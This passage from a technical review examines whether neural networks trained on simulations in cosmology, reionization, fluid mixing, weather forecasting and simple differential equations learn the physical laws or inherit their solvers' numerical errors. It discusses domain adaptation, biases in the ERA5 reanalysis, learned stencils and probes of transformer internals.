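| σ8 | Astrid | 14.5% | 12.8% | 12.9% |
| σ8 | EAGLE | 12.7% | 11.8% | 12.9% |

For Ωm, the changes are smaller than the variation between retrained networks, which is 2 to 3 percentage points. For σ8, the typical network is hardly more accurate than a constant answer of 0.8. Its average bias on Astrid fell from 0.13 to 0.02, but the constant answer has no average bias. The best network is more accurate than the constant answer, and Jo and colleagues report that its predictions follow the true values more closely than before. However, someone with a real map could not tell which retrained network would transfer best.

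The training also raised the σ8 error on the familiar suites, from 4.2 to 7.4 percent on IllustrisTNG and from 4.9 to 7.9 percent on SIMBA, while the Ωm errors barely changed. Some of the information that identifies a suite evidently also helps to determine σ8. Strengthening the penalty first reduced errors on the new suites, then increased them as the network lost information common to all the suites.

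### Domain adaptation for galaxy clusters

In domain adaptation, a network also trains on examples of the data it will be used on, without the correct answers. Swierc and colleagues did this with noisy images of gravitational lenses. *The Importance of Being Adaptable* (Ntampaka, Ćiprijanović and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to two sets of simulations that also differ in their physics. The networks estimate a galaxy cluster's mass from the temperature and distribution of its hot gas, as an X-ray telescope would measure them. The team trained them on Magneticum clusters and used IllustrisTNG clusters in place of real observations.

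They compared the networks with a standard formula based on Y_X, the mass of the gas multiplied by its temperature.

| Method | Scatter on Magneticum | Scatter on IllustrisTNG | Typical offset on IllustrisTNG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y_X formula, refitted to each simulation | 7.4% | 5.4% | None, by construction |
| Ordinary network | 6.1% | 7.5% | About 5% too low |
| Network trained on artificially varied clusters | 7.8% | 8.4% | About 5% too low |
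| Network with domain adaptation | 7.7% | 7.6% | About 7% too low |

The ordinary network beat the formula by 17 percent on Magneticum and did about 40 percent worse on IllustrisTNG. This comparison gives the formula an advantage, because it was refitted to each simulation and the networks were not. The Magneticum version of the formula was also biased when applied to IllustrisTNG without refitting. Astronomers can refit the formula to real clusters by measuring some masses independently, from how the clusters bend the light of galaxies behind them.

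One difference between the simulations may partly explain why the network did worse on IllustrisTNG. In Magneticum, when a cluster's gas mass gives too high an estimate, its temperature tends to give one that is too low, so the errors partly cancel when the two are combined. In IllustrisTNG, both estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction, so a network that had learned to use the cancellation would do worse there. The two datasets also differ in resolution, subgrid models, cosmological constants and the simulated telescope, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause of the failure.

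The network with domain adaptation compresses each cluster's measurements into three numbers and learns to reconstruct the measurements from them, using clusters from both simulations. It learns to predict mass from the three numbers using Magneticum alone. After training, the three numbers covered almost the same range of values in both simulations, and the scatter was nearly equal, but the predicted masses were still too low. Matching the two populations does not ensure that the same three numbers correspond to the same mass. If clusters with identical gas have different masses in the two simulations, training on examples without masses cannot correct the error.

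Ntampaka and colleagues use "overspecialization" to mean learning unphysical features of one simulation. An overspecialized network still does very well on new examples from the same simulation, whereas an overfitted network memorises chance details of its training examples and does badly on new ones.

### Training on several reionization simulators

The most recent of these studies concerns reionization, the period when radiation from the first galaxies ionized the hydrogen between them. Solt, Pober and Bach (2026), in *Mitigating Simulator Dependence in AI Parameter Inference for the Epoch of Reionization*, trained networks to infer how long reionization lasted from simulated radio maps. They used 2,400 training examples each time, drawn from one, two or three simulators. On simulators left out of training, the mean squared error fell from 0.32 with one training simulator to 0.17 with two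 and 0.13 with three. On the simulators used in training, it rose from 0.01 to 0.02 and then 0.03.

Part of this improvement may come from the similarity between two of the simulators rather than from diversity. Three of the four simulators are versions of one program, 21cmFAST, and two of those versions differ only in whether they mark a whole sphere as ionized or just the cell at its centre. Networks transferred easily between these two. When one of them is the test simulator, the other appears in a third of the training sets drawn from one simulator, two thirds of those drawn from two, and all of those drawn from three. The average error would therefore fall as simulators were added, even if the remaining ones contributed nothing.

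The individual results support this for the whole-sphere version. A network trained only on that version's twin had an error of 0.02. Adding a third version of 21cmFAST to the training data raised the error to 0.03, and also adding the fourth simulator, zreion, raised it to 0.06, perhaps because the training data then included fewer examples from the twin. Adding zreion did help on the third version, which assumes that galaxies of all masses are equally efficient at ionizing gas, where the error fell from 0.28 to 0.20. On zreion itself, the simulator least like the others, training on more simulators did not clearly reduce the error. The zreion result is the most relevant one if the real universe differs from every simulator as much as zreion differs from 21cmFAST.

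Changing only the marking rule, a numerical choice, made little difference. Networks trained on the central-cell version had an average error of 0.03 on the whole-sphere version but 0.17 on the version with different galaxy physics. This suggests that the assumed physics mattered more than the marking rule, although the version with different physics also came from a larger simulated volume, which may explain some of the error.

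### Errors that the codes share

A network can transfer perfectly between two codes and still be wrong if both make the same error, as forward and backward Euler do with the spring's frequency. The cosmological codes have a lot in common. The gravity codes all used the same number of dark matter particles and the same box size, and all but one started their varied runs from initial states computed by the same approximation. The four reionization simulators all used density maps from 21cmFAST, because zreion cannot produce its own. Shao and colleagues found that the networks depended on Rockstar only because they tested them on SUBFIND, which changed a component that every code had shared. Experimenters could change other shared components one at a time, as Patel did with schemes.

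A passed test can also miss small errors. The Ωm network's error is about 6 percent, mostly because the simulated volume is small and contains only a few thousand halos. In any single estimate, this could hide a smaller error due to Gadget. Current surveys aim for errors of about one percent. Shao and colleagues expect larger volumes to make the networks more precise, but warn that their accuracy would need to be checked again.

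Training for agreement between codes has the opposite weakness. It keeps what the suites have in common, whether or not it is correct, and can remove correct physics that only one suite contains. Suppose SIMBA modelled the hot gas produced by its black holes correctly and the other suites did not. The classifier used by Jo and colleagues would recognise SIMBA by that gas, and training would penalise the network for using it.

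Astronomers can correct a biased estimate of cluster mass with independent measurements of real clusters. Ntampaka and colleagues point out that this does not work for constants such as Ωm, because there is only one universe to measure. A network adjusted to give the accepted value would provide no new information about the constant.

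## Comparisons with laboratory and observational data

A real spring or atmosphere has no truncation error, and measuring it can expose mistakes common to every simulation code, such as a missing force or a poor subgrid model. Measurement is also the only way to find out whether the simulated law describes nature.

When a network disagrees with a measurement, the cause is hard to identify. The physical law may be incomplete, the solver may have distorted it, the network may have fitted its training data badly, the starting state may be wrong, or the instrument may be inaccurate.

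Agreement can also mislead, because these errors can cancel. Suppose friction damps a real spring at a rate of 0.05, but a programmer leaves friction out of the law and generates training data using backward Euler with a step of 0.1. The solver adds false damping at a rate of 0.04975, so a network that copies the solver will match the real decay almost exactly. Its frequency will be 0.2 percent too low, but after ten oscillations it will be only 7 degrees behind in phase, and the motion will have shrunk to 4 percent of its original size. Retraining the network on data from a smaller solver step would show that the match was a coincidence.

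### Rayleigh–Taylor mixing

The Rayleigh–Taylor instability occurs when a heavy fluid lies on top of a lighter one. Small ripples at the interface grow into rising bubbles and sinking spikes, which break up into turbulence. At late times the thickness h of the mixed layer grows roughly as

h = 2αAgt²,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and A, the Atwood number, is the difference between the two densities divided by their sum. The growth coefficient α is about 0.06 to 0.07 in most laboratory experiments but only 0.02 to 0.03 in idealised simulations. Researchers have argued for decades about why.

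The leading explanation is that the simulations and experiments start from different states. Idealised simulations begin with short ripples, which have to merge before large bubbles can form. In a laboratory tank, pulling out the barrier between the fluids also creates long ripples, which start growing at once.

Other explanations involve diffusion. In many simulations the dissolved substance spreads about as fast as momentum, whereas salt in water spreads roughly 700 times more slowly than momentum. The numerical scheme can add diffusion by smearing the density jump at the interface, which weakens the buoyancy force and lowers α. In 2002 George and colleagues obtained higher growth rates with front-tracking codes, which avoid this smearing.

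In *Emergent Transfer of a Physics Foundation Model from Simulation to Laboratory Turbulence*, Mukhopadhyay, Nixon and colleagues (2026) tested Walrus, a 1.3-billion-parameter foundation model. They pretrained it on 18 sets of simulations that excluded the Rayleigh–Taylor instability, then fine-tuned it on three simulations of that instability. On a new run from the same code, it gave the correct α of about 0.02. Its energy spectrum was off by 4 percent at intermediate wavelengths, or by 11 percent when it was fine-tuned on only one simulation. This part of the study can't show whether Walrus learned the physics or the solver, because the training and test runs came from the same code.

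The laboratory test needed a separate two-dimensional model because the cameras recorded only a vertical plane through the tank. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues fine-tuned Walrus again on ten planar slices of one simulation, each containing the concentration and the two in-plane velocity components. They then gave the model the first two frames of a laboratory recording and had it predict the rest "zero-shot", meaning without any training on laboratory data.

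| Fine-tuning | First frames | Late-time result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated slices | Two from a simulation | α about 0.02 |
| Simulated slices | Two from the laboratory | α about 0.07 |
| Simulated slices | One from the laboratory | α well above 0.02, towards the laboratory range |
| None | Two-dimensional laboratory frames | Unstable |
| Simulated slices, then two laboratory recordings | Two from the laboratory | α still in the laboratory range, with a better early stage |

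### Did the starting state raise the growth rate?

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues take the first two rows as evidence that initial conditions play a crucial role in the gap between simulations and experiments. With the same weights, the network gave a low α from simulated frames and a high one from laboratory frames, so the difference came from the frames. But besides their long ripples, the laboratory frames contain measurement noise, effects of the tank walls and camera artifacts, none of which appeared in the fine-tuning simulations.

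Its errors may therefore be larger on these frames, and such errors could raise α. The study computes α from the thickness h and its rate of growth h':

α = (h')² / (8Agh).

Because α depends on the square of the growth rate, a network that makes a layer of given thickness grow 1.9 times too fast will raise α from 0.02 to 0.07. Velocity errors that grow with the flow could keep α high. Simple blurring is a less likely cause. It would thicken the layer, but a layer that spreads only by steady diffusion grows as the square root of time, so the computed α would soon fall towards zero.

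Some controls in the paper limit this possibility. The network didn't exaggerate α when the rollout started from simulated frames like those it was trained on. Rollouts without fine-tuning were unstable, so the laboratory value isn't simply what any smooth model would produce. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also trained separate models to use one, two or three input frames. α rose in all of them, but the two-frame model, which they feature in the main text, agreed best with the laboratory. The increase is therefore better established than the exact value of 0.07.

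None of these controls isolates the long ripples. One test that could is to start the simulation code with long ripples and check whether the network predicts the same increase in α. Another is to add camera noise to ordinary simulated frames, which should leave α near 0.02 if noise isn't the cause. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report neither test.

The table does not by itself rule out numerical diffusion as the main reason for the low simulated values. If the network copied its training solver's diffusion and applied it equally to the laboratory frames, it reached 0.07 despite that diffusion, which could then hardly be the main reason. But a network may smear an unfamiliar interface less than its solver would, and the sharper interface could contribute to the faster growth. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues do not measure how much the network diffuses the laboratory interface, so their result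 leaves both possibilities open.

Older studies give more direct evidence that the starting state contributes to the gap between simulations and experiments, because they changed it on purpose. Simulations came closer to the laboratory values when they began with ripples like those in experiments, and the gap also narrowed when experiments began with ripples like those in simulations. The Walrus result agrees with these studies but adds only modest evidence.

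A correct α is also weak evidence that the network learned the law. The rollout did not follow the experiment closely before about time 25 in the study's units, which Mukhopadhyay and colleagues expected because the training simulations contain no moving barrier. This mismatch can persist, leaving the mixed layer too thick or too thin, without affecting α. At late times the formula for h makes √h grow linearly with time, and α depends only on the slope of that line.

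The test was also small, with three of the six laboratory recordings used for scoring, two for the later fine-tuning and one for validation. All six were planar slices of a three-dimensional flow. Fluid moves in and out of the plane, so a slice's current state does not determine its next one, and the network must have filled in the missing motion from what was typical in its training simulation.

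### Weather records with a solver inside

Most neural weather models learn from a reanalysis, usually ERA5 from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A reanalysis is a record of past weather that blends observations with short forecasts from a numerical model. The observations bring the record closer to the real atmosphere, but where they are sparse, the numerical model has more influence. *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (2026) describes a network trained this way as a model of a model.

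The blending can also introduce jumps into the weather record, because ERA5 fits the observations in separate 12-hour windows that meet at 09:00 and 21:00 UTC. *A Global Assessment of Diurnal Discontinuities in ERA5 Tropospheric Zenith Total Delays* (Yuan, Blewitt and colleagues, 2025) compared ERA5 with ten years of satellite-navigation data, using the delay that the air adds to each signal, expressed as a length. ERA5's average daily cycle had jumps at 32.8 percent of the 6,437 stations. The jumps averaged 2.2 millimetres, while the real delay changed by 0.3 millimetres from one hour to the next. Most of the jumps came from errors in humidity.

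Networks can learn these artificial jumps. Clare, Gahlen and colleagues (2026), in *HourGlass*, trained a network to fill in the hours between six-hourly forecasts, and it reproduced the jumps when trained on ERA5. They therefore switched to uninterrupted stretches of ECMWF's numerical forecasts, which have no window boundaries. Training on ERA5 first and fine-tuning on the forecasts gave nearly the same continuity as training on the forecasts alone.

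The forecasts introduced a different bias. For a regional version covering the Nordic countries, Clare and colleagues used a numerical model whose rainfall starts close to the observed amount and then drifts upwards. Their training data began six hours into each forecast, when rainfall had already risen. When they ran the network between two analyses, which are estimates of the current weather and don't have this drift, it increased the rainfall towards the middle of each six-hour gap, apparently because it had learned the numerical model's wetter climate. However, rain gauges miss some rain in windy weather, so the numerical model's true excess is smaller than the difference between its rainfall and the gauge measurements.

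He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also argue in *FlowCast-ODE* that hourly networks learn false dynamics from ERA5. The errors of their hourly model grew faster around 09:00 to 10:00 and 21:00 to 22:00 UTC. But they scored the model against ERA5, which jumps at those hours, so even a perfectly smooth forecast would show a sudden increase in error. The forecasts' kinetic energy was smoother than ERA5's, which suggests that the model had not fully copied the jumps.

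He and colleagues pretrained on states six hours apart to avoid the problem. The longer interval makes the jump a smaller part of the change the network has to learn, but doesn't remove it. The step from 06:00 to 12:00 still crosses the boundary at 09:00, while the step from 00:00 to 06:00 crosses none.

### Occasional errors and persistent ones

An error that appears only on some days is a clearer test of what a network has learned. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (Christensen, Barker and colleagues, 2026) compared ERA5 with six-hour forecasts from GraphCast, a Google DeepMind network trained on ERA5. ERA5's 06:00 UTC temperatures over the Ethiopian Highlands were several degrees higher than the forecasts on about 7 percent of dates from 2014 to 2016.

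The fault was in ERA5. Some Ethiopian weather stations often report at 09:00 UTC, which is noon there, instead of 06:00. The reanalysis compared these noon temperatures with its forecast for 06:00. It usually rejected them as too far from the forecast, but occasionally one passed the check and made ERA5 too warm over a wide area.

These events had little effect on GraphCast's forecasts, although they occurred throughout its training data. On days without one, its forecasts for the region were 0.14 °C too warm on average. This bias is higher than in 98.8 percent of land areas of the same size, but biases of this magnitude, warm or cold, are common. After six hours, forecasts that started from a false warm state were about 0.1 °C colder than those that started from a normal state, which is small compared with the initial error of about 3 °C.

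The warm bias is about what squared-error training should produce, since a network that can't predict the errors would add their average to every forecast. Christensen and colleagues sampled five periods between 1980 and 2016, in which the events affected between 0.5 and 8 percent of dates, or 4.4 percent on average. At 3 °C each, the events would raise the average by 0.13 °C. The close match may be a coincidence, since biases of this size are common.

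ERA5's subgrid formulas for clouds and rising air produce too much drizzle and too little heavy rain. Averaging can't remove this error because it is present nearly all the time. In *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model*, Schmitt, Delorme and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this bias in ECMWF's network AIFS comes from the training data. They kept AIFS's architecture, training objective and ERA5 atmospheric variables, but replaced ERA5's rainfall with satellite estimates from the IMERG dataset.

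The retrained network, Laxmi, reduced excess drizzle by 33 percent. It forecast daily rainfall above 50 millimetres 68 percent as often as it appeared in the satellite record. The ordinary AIFS and ECMWF's numerical model both did so only about 30 percent as often, as one would expect if the network had inherited the numerical model's bias. Laxmi's score for probabilistic rainfall forecasts was 19.3 percent better than the ordinary network's one day ahead and 3.4 percent better ten days ahead. Laxmi never forecast more than 300 millimetres in a day, while the numerical model forecast such rainfall about a tenth as often as it was observed.

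Since Schmitt and colleagues scored all the models against IMERG, Laxmi could also gain from copying that dataset's errors. IMERG generally agrees with radar and rain gauges better than other satellite records do, so some of the gain is probably real. Scoring both networks against radar and gauge data that neither was trained on would show how much of it is.

ERA5 is too warm in the lower stratosphere from 2000 to 2006, and ECMWF has published a corrected version for those years. *Efficient Generative AI Boosts Probabilistic Forecasting of Sudden Stratospheric Warmings* (2025) retrained a network with the corrected years. Its forecasts of some events changed, but its accuracy at a height of about 30 kilometres did not improve systematically. That height is above the biased region, and splicing the corrected years into the old record may have created new jumps, so the experiment is weak evidence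 of how much the bias itself matters.

### Choosing what counts as the truth

Many weather benchmarks have the same weakness as tests on new runs of the solver that produced the training data. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of neural climate models, trains the models only on ERA5 and also scores them against ERA5, though it acknowledges ERA5's flaws.

A second record helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) repeated some of its comparisons with ECMWF's operational analyses instead of ERA5 and got broadly similar results. But both records rely on versions of the same numerical model, and the false warmth over Ethiopia appears in both.

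The starting state can also cause a failure that looks like bad physics. Forecasters can't wait for a reanalysis, so they start their networks from operational analyses. According to *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), current operational analyses use a grid of about 9 kilometres, compared with 31 for ERA5, and treat the sea surface differently. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) warns that the mismatch may grow as operational systems change. If a forecast gets worse after such a change, the network may have learned the weather well but received an unfamiliar input.

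### Networks trained on observations alone

Some groups train forecasting networks without data from numerical models. ECMWF's GraphDOP, examined in *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025), is a global network trained only on observations. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) presents ObsCast, a regional network that uses no numerical model data in training or operation. The paper reports state-of-the-art results for short-range, high-resolution regional forecasts. It also states that systems trained entirely on observations still perform significantly worse than operational numerical models, whereas networks trained on reanalysis now outperform those models.

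Observations can also supplement a reanalysis. Google's *WeatherNext 3* (2026) takes in recent satellite data, which lets it start a new forecast every hour instead of every six hours. Its rainfall data come from a separate record based on satellite radar. It beats its predecessor and a recent version of AIFS on most measures, but those measures compare forecasts with analyses, which themselves depend partly on a numerical model.

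A network trained only on observations can't inherit a solver's truncation error or its rainfall formulas, but it can still learn biases from the instruments and their placement. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) lists sparse coverage and uneven data quality among the main difficulties. Christensen and colleagues add that a network that forecasts only at weather stations would leave many people in the tropics without a forecast.

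Networks trained on observations could, in principle, help show which errors come from the solver. An experimenter could train one network on observations and an identical one on a reanalysis of the same period, then test both against measurements from instruments that contributed to neither the training data nor the reanalysis. An error found only in the second network would suggest a problem in the reanalysis, and perhaps in its numerical model. However, the reanalysis also fills gaps between observations, so the two training sets would differ in how much of the atmosphere they covered as well as in whether a solver had shaped them.

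## Inspecting the update rule inside the network

Testing a network's outputs shows how it behaves on the inputs tested. A researcher who can read the network's update rule can calculate its response to any other input. *Can Data-Driven Dynamics Reveal Hidden Physics?* (2025) argues that networks can learn physics from data, but that researchers need better ways to explain how the networks reach their predictions. The clearest results come from networks with only a few weights.

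### A stencil with three weights

Heat spreads along a rod according to u_t = k u_xx, where k is the diffusion coefficient. The simplest scheme for this law is

u_new = u + r (u_left − 2u + u_right),  with r = kΔt/Δx².

The pattern 1, −2, 1 is called a stencil. A convolutional layer with three weights, no bias and no nonlinearity has the same form, so training only has to find the three numbers.

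*Studying Shallow and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks as Learned Numerical Schemes* (Queiruga, 2019) trained such a layer on exact solutions of the heat equation. Once the old value of u was subtracted and the result divided by r, the weights in all five runs were within 0.3 percent of 1, −2, 1. When a second network scored the predictions in place of the usual squared error, one run gave 1.40, −1.15, 1.40. These weights don't add up to zero, so we can tell without running a test that they would wrongly make the interior of a uniformly warm rod 66 percent hotter at every step.

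The successful runs recovered a numerical scheme rather than the law. With Queiruga's grid and time step, r is about 0.4, so the layer gives a weight of 0.2 to the point and 0.4 to each neighbour. Under the law, the weights over the same time step are about 0.45 for the point, 0.24 for each neighbour and 0.04 for the next points out. The two rules nearly agree on smooth profiles, but on the shortest wave the grid can represent, the layer reverses the wave and keeps 60 percent of its height, while the law leaves 2 percent. Three weights can't represent the law's rule, so the layer has a truncation error even though its training data had none.

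Moving u to the left-hand side and dividing by Δt gives

(u_new − u)/Δt = k (u_left − 2u + u_right)/Δx²,

which becomes the heat equation only as Δt and Δx go to zero. One trained layer has a single grid and a single time step, so its weights do not show what happens in that limit. A researcher would have to retrain it on several grids and check that r changes in proportion to Δt/Δx².

*An Interpretable Convolutional Neural Network Framework for Fluid Dynamics* (Agyei-Baah, Rahman and Smith, 2026) trained the same kind of layer on data from different sources. Its main example was a fluid between two walls, whose velocity also obeys the heat equation. The weights below are scaled so that the standard stencil is 1, −2, 1.

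| Source of the data | Flow | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forward Euler solver | Sudden jump in velocity at one wall | 1.00003, −1.99997, 1.00003 |
| Exact solution | The same | 1.097, −2.199, 1.094 |
| Exact solution | Smooth start, one moving wall | 0.99, −1.98, 0.99 |
| Exact solution | Fluid at rest, one wall starts moving | 0.39, −1.27, 0.77 |
| Exact solution | One sine wave, both walls still | 0.14, −0.38, 0.15 in one run; −0.04, −0.03, −0.04 in another |

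In the first two rows, the weights differ clearly depending on whether the data came from the solver. Most of that difference comes from the jump, since the smooth flow gives nearly the standard stencil even with exact data. Measured against the exact solution, the layer trained on exact data was more accurate early in a rollout, but the one trained on solver data was more accurate later. Training minimised the error of single steps, and the jump distorted the weights for the rest of the run.

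The weights in the last two rows reflect regularities of the dataset. The lopsided weights reverse when the other wall moves, although diffusion has no preferred direction. For the sine wave, the two neighbours of any point add up to 1.89 times the value at that point, so any symmetric weights fit if the middle weight plus 1.89 times the outer weight is about −0.11. Both runs in the table meet this condition, as does 1, −2, 1. Agyei-Baah and colleagues saw the same failure with solver data, so it comes from the choice of flow.

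If the network were linear, its weights would also show whether it had learned the upwind scheme or the physical law. When a wave moves half a cell per step, the upwind scheme gives weights of 0.5 and 0.5 to the two nearest points. Following the law on a 64-cell grid requires weights of 0.64 for each of these points, −0.21 for each of the next pair, 0.13 for each of the pair after that, and so on around the domain.

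### A rule for a moving particle

Desai and Strachan (2020), in *Parsimonious neural networks learn interpretable physical laws*, searched for a readable rule in a slightly larger network. The network predicted the position x and velocity v of a particle one step ahead, in a force field like the one between two atoms. It had 20 adjustable weights and contained a smaller, already trained network that supplied the force F. A genetic algorithm chose which weights to train and which to fix at simple values such as 0, 1, Δt/2 or Δt. It scored each choice on both accuracy and simplicity.

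The best network computed

x_new = x + 1.0001 v Δt + 0.9997 (Δt²/2m) F(x + vΔt/2),

v_new = v + 0.9997 (Δt/m) F(x + vΔt/2),

where m is the particle's mass. With every decimal coefficient set to 1, this is the position Verlet integrator, a symplectic scheme that moves the particle for half a step, applies the force there, and moves it for another half step. It is also time-reversible, so reversing the velocity makes the particle retrace its path. Desai and Strachan trace the error of 3 parts in 10,000 to small inaccuracies in the force network.

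An ordinary network had errors of only about 10⁻⁵ per step, but its energy drifted in long runs and it could not retrace its path. The search also found networks that fitted the data better than position Verlet but conserved energy less well and were not reversible, so choosing by prediction error alone would have selected the wrong network. These networks probably fitted better because a more flexible rule can reduce position Verlet's truncation error by giving up its symmetry.

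The training data came from a numerical trajectory with steps a tenth as long as the network's, so the network did not simply copy one step of the solver. But the search made position Verlet easy to find, since the weights it could choose from included Δt/2 and the network already had the force. The rule is also still a numerical scheme, and for the frictionless spring with a step of 0.1 it gives a frequency of 1.0004 instead of the exact value of 1.

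Desai and Strachan found that they could also train the force network if they fixed some of the other weights to those of the Verlet scheme. The theory of inverse modified equations predicts that the learned force would compensate for part of the scheme's error. For the spring, the stiffness that gives the right frequency is 0.9992 instead of 1. The force would therefore need to be corrected before reading Newton's second law from such a network.

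With friction added, the best rule multiplied the velocity by 1 − γΔt/m before applying the force, where γ is the damping constant. The exact factor for friction alone is e^(−γΔt/m), so the rule handles friction the way forward Euler does. Again, the rule matches the physical law only as the time step goes to zero.

### Which method does a transformer use?

Transformers have too many weights to read this way. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, instead proposed three numerical methods that a transformer might use and looked for the quantity that each one requires. They trained 25 small transformers on 5,000 series of positions and velocities from frictionless springs with different frequencies and time steps, all computed from the exact solution. Each transformer predicted the next state from the states so far.

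For the spring's law y' = A y, the candidates were:

- a linear multistep method, which combines several earlier states and their slopes and needs the matrix AΔt;
- a Taylor expansion, which needs powers of AΔt, of which they tested mainly the third;
- the matrix exponential, which multiplies the latest state by e^(AΔt) and is exact for any step.

The researchers first trained linear probes, which are simple formulas for estimating each matrix from the transformer's internal activity. A probe can succeed even if the transformer never uses the matrix, so they also ran the probes in reverse, predicting the internal activity from the matrix. They then replaced the real activity with this prediction and checked whether the transformer could still predict the spring's motion.

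| Test | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in the matrix that the best probe recovers | 66% | 67% | 84% |
| Correlation between probe quality and the transformer's accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Variation in internal activity that the matrix explains, at best | 42% | 53% | 78% |
| Transformers that still beat guessing after the replacement | 44% | 44% | 72% |

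The matrix exponential did best on every test. In another intervention, Kantamneni and colleagues computed the matrix for a different time step or frequency and inserted the corresponding activity. The transformers' predictions changed as expected, most reliably with the matrix exponential. The other two methods may score well only because their matrices are related to it. When the researchers generated artificial activity from the matrix exponential, e^(AΔt), alone, the probes for the other methods scored about as well as on the real transformers.

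The evidence was much weaker for springs with friction, where the matrix exponential explained at most 16 percent of the variation in internal activity and the researchers reported no successful interventions. They also say their experiments do not rule out other methods working alongside the matrix exponential.

Even for frictionless springs, the result does not show that the transformers had learned the differential equation. Three consecutive states are usually enough to work out the matrix that takes each state to the next, using linear algebra. That matrix is e^(AΔt) for exact data but would be I + AΔt for forward Euler data, so a transformer that inferred the matrix from Euler data would appear to be using Euler's method. Repeating the study on Euler data would show whether the transformers still use the exact solution or infer whichever matrix produced the data.

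### A network's method and its errors

The networks of Desai and Strachan and of Kantamneni and colleagues use different methods from the ones that generated their data. This is often unavoidable, because an implicit solver finds each new state by solving equations, while a network usually computes it in one pass through a fixed series of layers. *From inverse problems to neural operators* (2026) argues that this difference prevents a network trained on a nonlinear solver from generalising, even if training determines all its weights. That conclusion assumes that the network should reproduce the solver's procedure. But in Koehler and Thuerey's diffusion model, the difference in form brought the model closer to the law on short waves.

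A network can use a different method from the solver and still make the same errors. Patel's Fourier networks work on whole waves instead of neighbouring cells, yet they reproduced the upwind scheme's damping almost exactly. A researcher who finds an unfamiliar method inside a network therefore still has to work out which equation the method solves to tell whether the network has avoided the solver's errors.

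### Recovering the truncation terms as an equation

Equation-discovery methods like SINDy can do this. Thaler, Paehler and Adams (2019), in *Sparse Identification of Truncation Errors*, used it to recover modified equations from solver output. Their simplest test was first-order upwind on the advection equation with c = 1, 300 grid points and σ = 0.01. From a list of 210 candidate terms, the method selected six, all of them correct. The first four give

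u_t = −u_x + 0.00165 u_xx − 1.80 × 10⁻⁶ u_xxx + 1.44 × 10⁻⁹ u_xxxx − …

The diffusion coefficient matches the formula (c Δx/2)(1 − σ) with a relative error of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Even the sixth-derivative coefficient, 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, is correct to within 0.04 percent.

Thaler and colleagues repeated the fit on grids of 200 to 500 points. The coefficient of u_x stayed the same, while those of u_xx and u_xxx shrank in proportion to Δx and Δx². The extra terms are therefore numerical, like the spring's false friction, which depends on the solver step. Without this comparison, an analyst who didn't know where the data came from could take the fitted equation for a physical law with a little diffusion.

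The method needs very clean data and a carefully chosen starting state. On a single sine wave, u_xx is a multiple of u, so fitting cannot separate the two terms. Thaler and colleagues therefore optimised the starting profile to make the candidate terms as distinct as possible. On Burgers' equation, they recovered all eight target terms with errors below 0.3 percent, using 10,000 grid points. On the Korteweg–de Vries equation, some coefficients were wrong by 19 and 35 percent. They warn that if the list of candidates omits an important term, the fit often replaces it with a combination of wrong ones.

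They applied the method to the solver, not to a surrogate trained on it. Applying it to a surrogate's predictions would be a useful test. A surrogate that had copied this upwind solver should give a diffusion coefficient near 0.00165, and one that had learned the law should give a value near zero. The surrogate's own errors would probably hide the higher-order terms. When Thaler and colleagues tried physics-informed neural networks on the solver data, they could identify terms only up to u_xxx.

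### Features inside a foundation model

For large networks, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites one layer's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. They then try to work out what each feature represents. In *Sparse probes and murky physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to the middle layer of Walrus, the foundation model that other researchers later tested on laboratory mixing. The autoencoder had 22,528 features, of which 32 could be active at once.

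They studied shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and roll up into vortices. To find features related to the physics, they compared each feature's total activity over time with the flow's enstrophy, which is the squared local rotation rate summed over the whole flow. In the reference simulation, the best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy. But about a tenth of the features exceeded the significance threshold of 0.30, which they set by shuffling the enstrophy values in time. That threshold is probably too low, because quantities that change smoothly over time often correlate by chance, and shuffling removes the smoothness.

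Early in two simulations, some features marked the same regions, such as the channels between the sliding layers. This resemblance later disappeared, and the features did not correspond cleanly to familiar physical quantities. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald can't tell whether this comes from Walrus itself or from the limits of studying one layer with one autoencoder.

They also compared Walrus's one-step predictions with the simulation. In the reference flow, the predictions looked almost identical to the simulation but had too little energy in medium-length waves and too much in short ones. This comparison measures how far Walrus departs from its solver, but doesn't show what Walrus inherited from it. The study doesn't isolate anything specific to the solver, because it has no second solver for the same flow and its spectral solver has little truncation error on smooth flows. A feature that follows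 enstrophy could reflect physical viscosity, numerical dissipation or both, since each reduces enstrophy.

Other groups have used sparse autoencoders on related networks. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) looks for physical features in a weather network, and *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026) uses features to adjust a fluid surrogate after training. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies physics-informed networks, which learn at least partly from the equation itself and so may have no solver to copy.

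### The response to small disturbances

*Spectral Audit of In-Context Operator Networks*, the source of Patel's measurement, uses the network's Jacobian to check how the network changes each wave in a small disturbance. This requires access to the network's gradients but not an interpretation of individual features.

One test used the Allen–Cahn equation, u_t = ε² u_xx + u − u³, which describes a material separating into two phases. Near u = 0, a disturbance with k crests grows at the rate 1 − 4π²ε²k². For ε = 0.05, waves with up to three crests grow and those with more decay. The network largely reproduced this change from growth to decay. In an advection test, a network trained on waves with up to eight crests gave the wrong phase for shorter waves, while one trained on up to sixteen was accurate over a wider range.

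The audit can find errors that an average prediction score hides, but it doesn't isolate solver-specific content either. For advection, the reference is the exact solution, and the training data contain no solver error. For Burgers' and Allen–Cahn, the reference is the derivative of a numerical solver, so a network that had copied that solver's truncation error would match the reference perfectly.

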